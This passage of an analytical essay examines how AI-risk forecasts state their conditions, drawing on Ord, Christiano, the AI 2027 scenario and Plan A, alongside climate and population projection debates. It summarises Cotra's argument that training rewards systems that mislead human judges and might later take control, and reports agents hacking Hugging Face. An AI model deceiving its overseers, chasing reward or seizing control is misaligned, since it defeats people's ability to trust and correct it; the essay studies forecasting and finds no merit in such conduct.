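Ord's reason for preferring the lower figure is good for readers who want to know what will probably happen, but less good for those deciding whether to act, because the efforts he counted on are partly their own. Someone who hears "1 in 6" and leaves the work to others is relying on a response that may not come. He dealt with this by publishing both figures, though he gave the default only as a metaphor that starts with "perhaps".

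He also warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which is more than the twofold difference between his two-bullet and one-bullet estimates. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* considers even that margin surprisingly narrow, and finds it unclear whether "unaligned AI" covers, for example, an AI system that faithfully serves a malicious owner. The choice of default still matters despite these uncertainties. If Ord has overestimated how dangerous AI is, both of his figures are too high, but the difference between them still reflects how much he thinks human effort reduces the risk.

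A default based on "today" also goes out of date. Ord's business as usual assumed that effort would stay at its level of about 2020, and a forecaster who uses the same words now assumes a different level. Some years after the book, Ord distinguished two ways in which a risk can come to look smaller. Action on climate change had lowered the risk by bringing emissions below what they would have been under business as usual. Scientists had also found evidence that temperatures would respond less to emissions than they had feared, in which case the risk had been lower all along. News of such action should lower an all-things-considered forecast if people did more than the forecaster expected, but it shouldn't change a forecast of what would have happened without the action.

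### Cotra's condition

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra put her condition in the title of a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She examined the most straightforward route she could imagine to "transformative" AI, meaning AI that brings the world into a very different future by causing an explosion of research and development. On this route, developers need very little technical innovation. They train one powerful neural network on a wide variety of difficult tasks and use human feedback to reward good performance.

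Her argument starts from the fact that human judges make mistakes and sometimes prefer a misleading answer to an honest one. A system that understands how its training works can then earn more reward by giving judges what they want to see than by being honest. Training therefore favours systems that pursue reward, or something else that reward happened to encourage, while appearing well behaved. Developers can't easily tell such a system from an honest one, because both behave well under supervision. Once many copies are doing research faster than people can follow, a system of this kind might get more of what it pursues by taking control than by continuing to obey.

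Cotra concluded that a takeover was more likely than not under three assumptions. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, without pausing before those systems could defeat humanity. The second is that the training method keeps working as developers scale it up. The third is that companies make only a "naive" safety effort, in which they work hard on everyday misbehaviour but take only the most obvious steps against a takeover, at least until AI starts doing substantial harm in the real world. The essay is about what follows from these assumptions, so a reader who wants an overall risk has to decide how likely they are. Someone who gives all three together a 30% chance and accepts her conclusion should put the risk at more than 15%, plus whatever risk remains if any of them fails.

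The qualification about real-world harm has since become important. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs 2026) reports that Paul Christiano discussed the attack in a public lecture that November. If an attack like that counts as substantial harm, the period Cotra described as naive should be over, and her conclusion now depends on what companies have done in response. That wouldn't show she was wrong, only that the condition of her forecast no longer held.

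Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* similarly claims that disaster is likely "by default" if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures. Neither Cotra nor Cold Takes has to predict politics, which helps a forecaster whose expertise is in AI. A commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* thought nobody could be very confident about the course of events between now and superintelligence, and compared this to the intuition that leads MIRI to talk about "default outcomes". But Cold Takes' condition about "specific countermeasures" is vague, and companies already take some measures, so the claim is as hard to disprove as MIRI's unless the forecaster says in advance which ones count.

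### What Christiano assumed in November 2026

Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, gave three public lectures in Toronto that November. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began with what he called his most important sentence, that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. If development continued as rapidly as possible, he said, a takeover in that period was "something like a coin flip". He hoped the true risk was lower because governments would slow development, but he thought it would be exceptionally high even then. He also saw "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months".

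Christiano's most alarming figure, the coin flip, assumes that companies build AI as fast as they can. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, reports it alongside the all-things-considered estimates Christiano had published in September, which gave a 4% chance that people would catastrophically lose control of AI in the next year, and a 15% chance that they would do so in the next three years. Christiano called these estimates subjective judgements. Dellinger adds that Christiano doesn't expect companies such as OpenAI to build that fast.

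Christiano made his claim about the next 6 to 12 months without a condition. When Patel (2026) asked him to put a number on it in *Paul Christiano*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved full speed ahead, without precautions that would significantly slow them, so the figure near 10% already includes some chance that they slow down. He then gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory, "if we do not slow". This second forecast is conditional, and it covers only the arrival of superintelligence, which might or might not take over.

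| When | Outcome | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | None | 15% |
| November, lecture | Takeover | 3 years | Development as rapid as possible | About 50% |
| November, interview | Takeover | 1 year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November, interview | Takeover | 1 year | Full speed, no precautions that slow it much | Significantly over 10% |
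| November, interview | Superintelligence | 1 year | No slowing | About 33% |

His figures for three years limit how likely he can have thought full speed was. If his overall figure was still 15% in November, he can't have given full speed more than a 30% chance, because a 30% chance of full speed with a 50% risk of takeover already adds 15%. He may well have raised his overall figure by then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, says that the board member's view had changed, and mentions hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. It is hard to tell how much he raised the one-year figure, because the 4% he gave in September was already "more like" 10% than 1% when compared by ratio, where the halfway point is about 3%.

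Other people's summaries soon dropped conditions and deadlines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, opens by saying that if people press ahead as fast as they can, "there is a 50% chance things end disastrously". This keeps the condition but omits the three-year deadline. Mowshowitz puts the one-year risk above 10% if nobody slows down significantly, and adds that probably nobody will. For anyone who believes that, the 50% figure is close to an unconditional forecast. If Christiano expects more restraint, the two disagree about what companies and governments will do, and may not disagree about AI.

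The word "slow" is also ambiguous. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) covers the second lecture, in which Christiano said there was no evidence that the current pace would slacken in the next four years. He was talking about whether progress would run into limits, whereas "if we do not slow" in the interview refers to slowing down on purpose. A person who read the headline and then heard about the coin flip could easily conclude that the condition was bound to hold. But Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which Constantin reports could take 6 to 12 months. He also told Patel it was "pretty likely" that people would need to slow the process, though that doesn't mean he expected them to do it.

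Other researchers made short-range statements in the same weeks, but about different outcomes or without a stated condition. Dellinger quotes Buck Shlegeris, the head of the safety group Redwood Research, who gave a chance of perhaps 20% that within a year problems with misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally. He included collateral damage such as major wars, so his estimate doesn't contradict Christiano's 10%. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose default trajectory is the one in *AI 2027*, said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, but he gave no probability and stated no condition.

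Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone need a default, just as forecasts of disaster do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees less than an even chance that an AI system able to take over AI research will exist by the end of 2027. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if "we do nothing to slow down" and no such system is near by the end of 2028. He says these timelines lengthen if companies or governments act together to limit the pace. He also distinguishes the arrival of a capable system from the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and from a takeover that everyone can see. An agreement among companies might delay the system's arrival by a year and give people time to prevent the other two events.

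### Projections and predictions in climate science

Climate scientists faced this problem earlier, because future warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, deals with it partly by using two separate terms. Its glossaries define a climate *prediction* as an attempt to estimate what the climate will actually do, and a *projection* as a model's result under assumptions, for example about technology and economic growth, that may or may not come true.

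In 2000 the IPCC published forty scenarios of future emissions. None of them assumed any new climate policy, but they differed greatly in their assumptions about population, wealth and technology. The IPCC gave no probabilities and declined to say which scenarios were more plausible. In 2001 it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C from 1990 to 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, complained in *Nature* that May that policymakers couldn't judge the danger from a range like this without knowing how likely 5.8 °C was. If experts didn't give them probabilities, they would supply their own, probably bad ones. For example, someone who thinks every temperature in the range is equally likely will put the chance of more than 3.5 °C at 52%. But results that depend on several inputs aren't all equally likely, even when the values of each input are. Two dice add up to seven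 six times as often as they add up to twelve, although every face is equally likely. Extreme warming similarly needs both high emissions and a climate that responds strongly to them.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the scenarios, refused in a reply that July. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, and that scenarios of how societies develop are different. Emissions depend on choices that people haven't yet made, and those choices depend on one another. They feared that experts' guesses would give a false sense of knowledge and lead people to dismiss real uncertainty. They thought researchers should study the whole range of possible outcomes instead of guessing the most likely one.

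Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a sort of compromise in *Science* the same month. They treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance that, without policies to limit climate change, warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9 °C. They did not estimate how likely it was that there would be no such policies.

For AI, Schneider's argument supports publishing an overall probability alongside any forecast that assumes nothing changes. People who hear only that the risk is about 50% if development continues at full speed will decide for themselves how likely full speed is, and many will take it for granted. Grübler and Nakićenović's argument supports giving the risk with and without a strong public response, and not guessing how likely that response is. As with p(doom), a figure averaged across scenarios is more useful to an engineer designing a sea wall than to a minister negotiating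 a climate treaty, because the minister's choices are among those the forecaster would have to guess.

Grübler and Nakićenović's case is weaker for AI in one respect. Climate modellers could leave predictions about society to others because they had tested physics for their own part of the problem, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. The probability of losing control if development continues at full speed is a judgement without a track record, just like the probability of a treaty. A researcher who gives only the first probability can cite ignorance of politics, but can't claim that only the second is a guess. Politics is also not always the harder part to predict. Christiano's shortest forecast covers a year, and guessing what governments will do about AI over a year is much easier than guessing what they will do about emissions over a century.

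### When "business as usual" was the worst case

A later dispute was about which scenario should be called the default. In 2011 climate modellers published four standard pathways for greenhouse gases. The highest, RCP8.5, was named for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface that it reaches by 2100. Its developers assumed no climate policy, a large population and heavy coal use. They placed it near the top of the range of no-policy scenarios, but many researchers who used it called it "business as usual". It was also convenient because strong heating makes the effects of climate change easier to distinguish from natural variation.

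Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in January 2020 that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5 as the likely result of inaction, though they thought it was still useful for exploring extreme risks. They pointed out that it required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which is more coal than some estimates say is recoverable. Clean energy had become much cheaper, and existing policies put the world on course for about 3 °C of warming, compared with nearly 5 °C under RCP8.5. They warned that exaggerating the likely result could make the problem seem beyond anyone's control and lead to defeatism.

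Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year. Total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had stayed within 1% of the scenario, and they argued that it remained the best match up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that it was already a poor guide to emissions from fossil fuels. The defence was stronger for the past than for the future, because the pathways had barely separated by 2020 and RCP8.5 depended on enormous growth in coal use later on. The IPCC still gave its scenarios no probabilities in 2021, but it said that the likelihood of emissions as high as RCP8.5 was low in light of recent developments in energy.

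Full-speed forecasts of AI could be mistaken for the default, as RCP8.5 was. They are clear, alarming and easier to analyse than a world of partial restraint, so researchers have reasons to study them however likely they are. Some people already call full speed "the current trajectory", which needs evidence that companies are building as fast as they can. A default can also be too mild. Coal use grew more slowly than RCP8.5 required, but AI has recently advanced faster than many forecasters expected, so a default based on the trends of a few years ago may now be too slow. A forecast's match with events so far is weak evidence for it if rival forecasts would have matched them too.

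### Population projections

Demographers faced this problem before climate scientists did. In 1972 Nathan Keyfitz pointed out that demographers call their figures projections, and that a projection can be wrong only if there is a mistake in the arithmetic, because it gives only the population that would result if births, deaths and migration followed certain assumptions. But the people who plan schools and pensions use the figures as forecasts because they have nothing better, and demographers know this when they choose their assumptions. In the 1930s American demographers assumed that the low birth rates of the Depression would persist, and concluded that the country's population would soon stop growing. Their arithmetic was right, but the baby boom broke the assumption, so the projection was a poor guide to how many classrooms a town should build.

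Keyfitz returned to the subject in 1981, after comparing past forecasts with what had happened. He found that forecasts were informative for the next ten or twenty years, but that beyond about a quarter of a century nobody really knew what the population would be. He thought it was no fairer to blame demographers for failing to see twenty years ahead than to blame geologists for failing to announce earthquakes, but that demographers had a duty to warn the public how large their errors were likely to be.

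AI forecasters who call a scenario "not a prediction" are in the position Keyfitz described. If they chose its assumptions because they found them plausible, and know that officials will plan around it, they still need to say how plausible they think the assumptions are. It is different if they describe what happens if nothing changes purely as a warning and expect people to prevent it, but they need to tell readers that.

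"If nothing changes" can mean that a level stays constant or that a trend continues, and the two can give very different results. In the main version of the United Nations' 2010 projections, birth rates kept changing roughly as past experience suggested, and the world population reached 10.1 billion in 2100. In another version, each country's birth rate stayed constant, and the population reached nearly 27 billion. Forecasts about AI safety involve the same choice between assuming that effort keeps growing and assuming that it stays at its current level. Few people mistook the 27 billion for a forecast, because the United Nations published the lower figure with it. Christiano's coin flip would be harder to misread if every report of it also gave his overall estimate for the same three years.

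## How the authors of AI 2027 stated their conditions

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a story of AI takeoff in 2025, then a policy plan and several dated forecasts in 2026. At first its members didn't make clear whether their dates allowed for people slowing AI down. By late 2026 they had said the dates didn't allow for this, and had separately described what they thought would happen if people did slow AI down.

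### A story with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI systems to speed up AI research, using each one to build the next. Chinese spies steal one of the systems early in 2027. Later that year, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the leading AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops to make its system's reasoning readable, people survive, and rockets leave to settle the solar system.

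AI 2027 says that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that the story is not a recommendation. Its authors worked through one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems, and on comments from more than 100 people. A footnote says that some people mix prediction with recommendation, hoping that the prediction will fulfil itself. The authors denied doing this and wrote that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

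AI 2027 has two endings that answer different questions. The authors wrote the race ending first, following their step-by-step guesses. They added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and they described it as their best guess about how humanity "could successfully muddle through". The slowdown ending is therefore a guess about the most likely route to a good outcome, assuming there is one. It doesn't imply that a good outcome is the most likely result of slowing down.

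The authors did not think the whole story was likely either. Kokotajlo said in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the chance of exactly this sequence of events was extremely small, and that it was one branch in a tree of possible futures. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers could treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about four in five of the futures he considered possible. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a sympathetic response, MIRI wished that the authors had warned more visibly of the backlash to expect from people who take forecasts too literally, instead of leaving that warning "tucked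 away" in places such as the first footnote.

An author who always picks the most likely next event will also tend to leave out political responses. Kokotajlo said that in an early draft, a Californian AI safety bill called SB 1047 became law. The real bill failed, and the published story has basically no meaningful regulation, which he described as "us reading the tea leaves on the trends". He was therefore predicting inaction rather than assuming it. Suppose governments have a 5% chance of taking decisive action on AI in any given month. Inaction is the better guess for each of the 33 months from the story's publication to the end of 2027, so an author who picks the most likely event every month will write a story in which governments never act. But the chance that they act at least once is 1 − 0.95³³, or about 82%. A step-by-step best guess can thus become a default trajectory even though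 its author never decided to hold politics constant.

### The decisions in the story

Saffron Huang's complaint about inevitability was partly about how *AI 2027* was presented. In a conversation published by Jessica, in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang argued that the authors' forecasting credentials and the smoothness of the story made its events seem bound to happen. *AI 2027* put its authors' hope that it wouldn't come true in a footnote, and didn't point out where people could change the course of events. Huang would have preferred a report on what drives AI progress and what anyone could do to redirect it. She also found it bleak that humanity's fate should depend on whether a committee votes six to four or four to six.

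*AI 2027* doesn't claim that its outcome is inevitable, because a human decision changes the ending. Huang is right, though, that the story gives readers little help in finding the other decisions. The opening chapters, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, contain several. In February 2027 an official gives the president a list of options that runs from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. The president listens to advisers from the technology industry and puts off any major action. *AI 2027* never says what its authors think would have followed if he had chosen differently. Ten decisions with two options each would produce 1,024 stories, so they couldn't have written an ending for every decision, but they could have listed the few they thought mattered most.

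Kokotajlo replied to Huang online, and she summarised his answer in the same conversation. He said the authors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and doubted they would influence events that much. They planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which people would understand better once they knew where the world was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to pull strings. Huang thought he underrated his influence, and asked why the authors hadn't waited and released everything together. Kokotajlo took the worry about influence more seriously when he spoke to jasmi.news, but said he would feel silly telling people the bus was heading for a cliff and asking them to keep quiet in case the driver accelerated.

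The words "by default" in Huang's summary don't quite fit the authors' stated aim of giving a best guess. A best guess about the future already includes the reactions its authors expect, whereas a default forecast leaves out at least some of them. The difference matters because someone with power, US vice president JD Vance, read the story. If he had persuaded the government to slow AI down, that would have made a best guess wrong but not a default forecast.

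### Defences that stand still

The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that as the leading AI system gains enormous powers, *AI 2027* also holds everyone else's ability to defend themselves nearly constant. Yet in the same story medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin thought that a civilisation capable of that could do much more to protect itself against a biological attack in 2030.

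Buterin estimated how much protection existing ideas could provide. Better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four. Telling people immediately that they were infected might cut it by another factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by another 1.5. Together, that would be an 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so these measures could lower that number to about one or below, where outbreaks stop growing. The estimate assumes that the measures work as well together as they do alone, and that nearly everyone adopts all three. Buterin admitted that some of his countermeasures were unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. But he argued that if the strongest AI system could cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could install lamps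 and filters.

*AI 2027* therefore comes close to making a frozen-effort assumption about defence. Buterin doesn't show that people would survive without that assumption. His defences require security forces that the leading system doesn't control, computers it can't break into, and a public debate it can't dominate, and he says the first condition may or may not hold. He also accepts that his argument is weaker if superhuman AI arrives very soon. He mainly disputes the idea that everything depends on whether the leading system is benevolent. In his view, how easily it could eliminate everyone else is "a knob" that people can turn by spreading defensive technology before anyone builds such a system. Many more people could take part in that than the ten committee members who vote in the story.

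### "As fast as is technically feasible"

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts for a milestone it calls Automated Coder. This is an AI system so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In an appendix, the group admitted that it had "not been very clear" about whether its dates were when milestones would really arrive, or when they would arrive if everything went as fast as was technically feasible, for example with no government intervention to slow it down. Its supplementary documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but its members hadn't thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The group decided that all its forecasts would from then on assume the fastest feasible pace, because it thought this "more informative to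 forecast" than trying to account for how likely various slowdowns were.

A simple model in the same update shows how the forecast depends on the condition. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The model assumes that *u* − 1, the extra speed due to AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current *u* of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a *u* of 20 at Automated Coder. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The calculation leaves out any slowdown caused by governments or cautious companies. If an agreement to limit research computing increased the doubling time to ten months, Automated Coder would take about 42 months and arrive in early 2030.

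The group gave a good reason for publishing a conditional forecast, but used it to justify publishing nothing else. If a forecaster includes slowdowns, a median of 2032 could mean that the technology is hard to build, or that it is easy to build and regulators will probably step in, and readers can't tell which. But to work out when Automated Coder will actually arrive, readers also need the probability of a slowdown and an estimate of its length. People who had just spent a year designing a treaty to slow AI down are better placed than most of their readers to estimate both.

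Changing the condition also makes old and new forecasts harder to compare. Suppose a forecaster used to give a 50% chance of Automated Coder by the end of 2029, which included a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond that date. If she now assumes no slowdown, her figure rises to 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, although she has learned nothing new about AI. The group said in August that its timelines had become slightly shorter, and it published charts of its members' changing views since 2021. Readers can't tell how much of any movement on those charts comes from members changing what they assumed.

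The condition also doesn't match the data. The group estimates future progress partly by extrapolating how fast companies have recently improved their systems and increased their revenue. If those companies already spend time on safety tests or delay some releases, their recent pace is slower than the fastest feasible one. A forecast extrapolated from that pace describes what happens if they carry on as now (the growing-effort default in the last section's invented example), not what happens if they go at full speed.

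The group's term "all-things-considered" makes the condition easier to miss. Its members use it for forecasts in which they have adjusted the model's results for factors the model leaves out. Brendan Halstead, for instance, thought the model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%. Both numbers assume that nobody slows AI down. But a few weeks earlier, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo had used the same term for his view that people would not solve the problems of superintelligence in time. That view depends heavily on what governments and companies do.

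### The forecast for 2027

In November, the group moved its forecast dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in response to a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that below 4%.

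They all now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They meant roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The rest of the post's title is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The text adds a condition in brackets, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The authors call it incredibly urgent to pause or slow development of the most advanced AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Someone who sees only the title will take it for an all-things-considered forecast, but the post is a warning, and its authors want people to make the condition false. If they succeed, 2027 will pass without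 an intelligence explosion and the title will look mistaken, but the conditional forecast in the text will remain untested.

The condition had changed since August. "As fast as is technically feasible" excludes every delay caused by law or caution, while "no substantial deliberate slowdown" permits small delays. The authors don't say in their summary how long a delay must be to count as substantial. The difference could matter with dates this close, since a three-month pause in the summer of 2027 could move an arrival from November into 2028.

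The evidence on whether the condition would hold was mixed. In July, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that making the companies go significantly slower than maximum speed "seems unlikely", as did any major deal with China. Axios' *First look*, published the same month, described a gridlocked Congress and a Trump administration that had only just come round to the idea of AI safety. But Kokotajlo also thought that governance was going better than he had expected a year or two before. The administration was more willing to restrain AI companies, members of Congress were talking about loss of control, and he saw some interest among the companies' own researchers in limiting the computing power spent on AI research. By November, Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, was calling for developers to temporarily stop improving their training algorithms.

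All of this made a slowdown too likely to ignore, though it didn't oblige anyone to slow down. Suppose that "likely" in AI 2027 means a 65% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 if no slowdown delays it beyond that year, and that the chance of such a slowdown is one in four. The overall chance that it arrives in 2027 is then 0.65 × 0.75, or 49%. On those invented figures, the forecast in the text would be correct, but the 2027 arrival suggested by the title would be slightly less likely than not.

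### Recommending a plan and predicting its effects

By then AI Futures Project had published the positive vision that Kokotajlo had promised Huang. *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, sets out "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China to avoid a race to superintelligence. In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029. AI companies then have to make their research public, dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders, and each side can destroy the other's new computing power if the deal collapses. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, when it would have arrived without the two governments' intervention.

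The authors compare Plan A with four alternatives that a president might choose in 2028 or 2029. In Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing", the companies race as fast as they can. In Plan C, the United States uses part of its lead over China for safety measures, which gains it a few months at most. Plan B adds efforts to hold back Chinese AI, possibly including sabotage. Plan S shuts down AI development. The comparison comes much closer to what Huang asked for, because readers can see who makes the choice, when, and what the authors expect to follow from each option.

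*AI 2040* also changes how the group describes its first scenario. It opens by saying that *AI 2027* predicted the race would end in extinction or in an "irreversible concentration of power". In 2025 Kokotajlo had called the slowdown ending the most detailed positive vision of the future with AI, though he blamed this on the lack of competition. The new description isn't a complete reversal, because Alexander had already remarked that a society like the one in the slowdown ending could fairly be called "technofeudalism". But in the original story a committee's vote decides between a bad ending and a fairly good one, whereas in the new description the race ends badly however the committee votes.

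The authors call Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They don't expect governments to adopt it, but they predict what would happen if governments did. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan "isn't another prediction" but describes what would happen if people carried it out, which is a conditional forecast.

AI 2027 doesn't always make clear which parts of the scenario are recommendations. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything apart from the main recommendations is a prediction, and he regretted that the group hadn't made this plainer. His example was a dividend that the US government pays to its citizens and later, at a lower rate, to foreigners. The group recommends a dividend with some foreign aid, but the lower rate is their guess at what politicians would do, and they would prefer foreigners to get more. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's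 launch post found unstated political assumptions as well. The reader pointed out that by 2028, political leaders in the scenario have accepted the AI safety community's view of AI and of the race with China, and nobody considers having the US government take over the AI companies.

Some of the evidence for the plan's effects comes from tabletop exercises. The group has run about a hundred, and in roughly ten of them the organisers stipulated that the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these went much better on average. In about two games, though, the countries limited computing power without making research transparent and learned little about how to make AI safe. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The exercises can suggest how governments might behave under a deal. But the plan's chance of success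 depends at least as much on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, which the exercises can't show because the person playing the AI decides whether it is on humanity's side.

### What the overall figure hides

According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5% to 20%. Even if Plan A happens, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and it is the best plan he knows of. Ord gave a similar figure, 1 in 6, for all existential risks over a century.

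An overall risk also requires a figure for what happens without Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks that loss of control is more likely than not under current conditions, so suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe without the plan is 60%. If the chance of Plan A is 5%, the overall risk is

0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.0075 + 0.57 = 0.5775, or about 58%.

If the chance of Plan A is 20%, it is

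0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.03 + 0.48 = 0.51, or 51%.

The plan cuts the risk from 60% to 15%, but the overall risk stays between 51% and 58% because most of the probability is on futures in which nobody adopts the plan. Readers who see only the overall risk therefore learn almost nothing about whether the plan works. The table shows what the overall risk would be if the plan eliminated the risk or had no effect on it.

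| Chance of Plan A | Plan removes all risk | Plan leaves 15% | Plan makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 58% | 60% |
| 20% | 48% | 51% | 60% |

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% without the plan, and the plan has a 5% chance of adoption. A person who thinks the plan perfect and a person who thinks it worthless will then give overall risk estimates only three percentage points apart. A low chance that governments will adopt a plan makes the overall forecast worse, but it isn't evidence that the plan would fail. Kokotajlo told Axios that a good plan is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore it, and the arithmetic supports him. If campaigning raised the chance of adoption from 5% to 20%, the overall risk would fall by nearly seven percentage points, provided that the plan itself causes the drop from 60% to 15%.

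The published figures don't fit together exactly. The 5% to 20% covers anything like Plan A, including weaker deals that might leave more risk, while Kokotajlo's 15% is for Plan A itself. Total catastrophe also differs from loss of control, since a small group could use AI to take power permanently while keeping the AI under control. The invented 60% is an average over very different futures, from a full-speed race to a complete shutdown. If a strict domestic law or a pause agreed by the companies is more likely than a treaty with China, the risk without Plan A could be well below the risk if nobody slows down.

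## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of AI catastrophe can change the chance of a catastrophe, because its readers include people who might prevent or cause one. If a published risk of 60% frightens governments into acting, the risk is no longer 60%. An all-things-considered forecast has to account for everything people will do, but publishing it gives them something new to react to. Some economists once concluded from this that no published forecast about society could be correct.

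### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton made the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" famous with a story about an imaginary bank in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The bank is sound until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it is insolvent. Enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money that the bank fails. The rumour was false at first, but depositors made it true by acting on it. Merton thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. He also noticed that the prophet will afterwards cite the failure as proof that he was right all along.

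Merton mentioned the opposite case only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". The usual name now is "self-defeating forecast". If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it. Popper also wrote about forecasts that influence events. He called this influence the "Oedipus effect", according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009).

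In another of Merton's examples, which is closer to AI, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and the growing stockpiles of weapons help bring the war about. Huang worried partly that *AI 2027* could fulfil itself in a similar way.

Merton's definition needs a small change to cover probabilities, because a forecast of 70% isn't simply true or false. A published probability is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the outcome more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the outcome less likely. The probability may still be accurate in either case.

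### Can a published forecast be right?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, invalidating the forecast.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the forecaster keeps to herself. Let *p* be the published probability and R(*p*) the true probability once people have reacted to it. The public forecast is correct if R(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a *fixed point* of R.

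At least one fixed point must exist if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published number never makes the true probability jump. The gap R(*p*) − *p* can't be negative when the forecaster publishes 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive when she publishes 1, because no probability is above 1. Since the gap never jumps, it must be exactly zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and that *p* is a fixed point.

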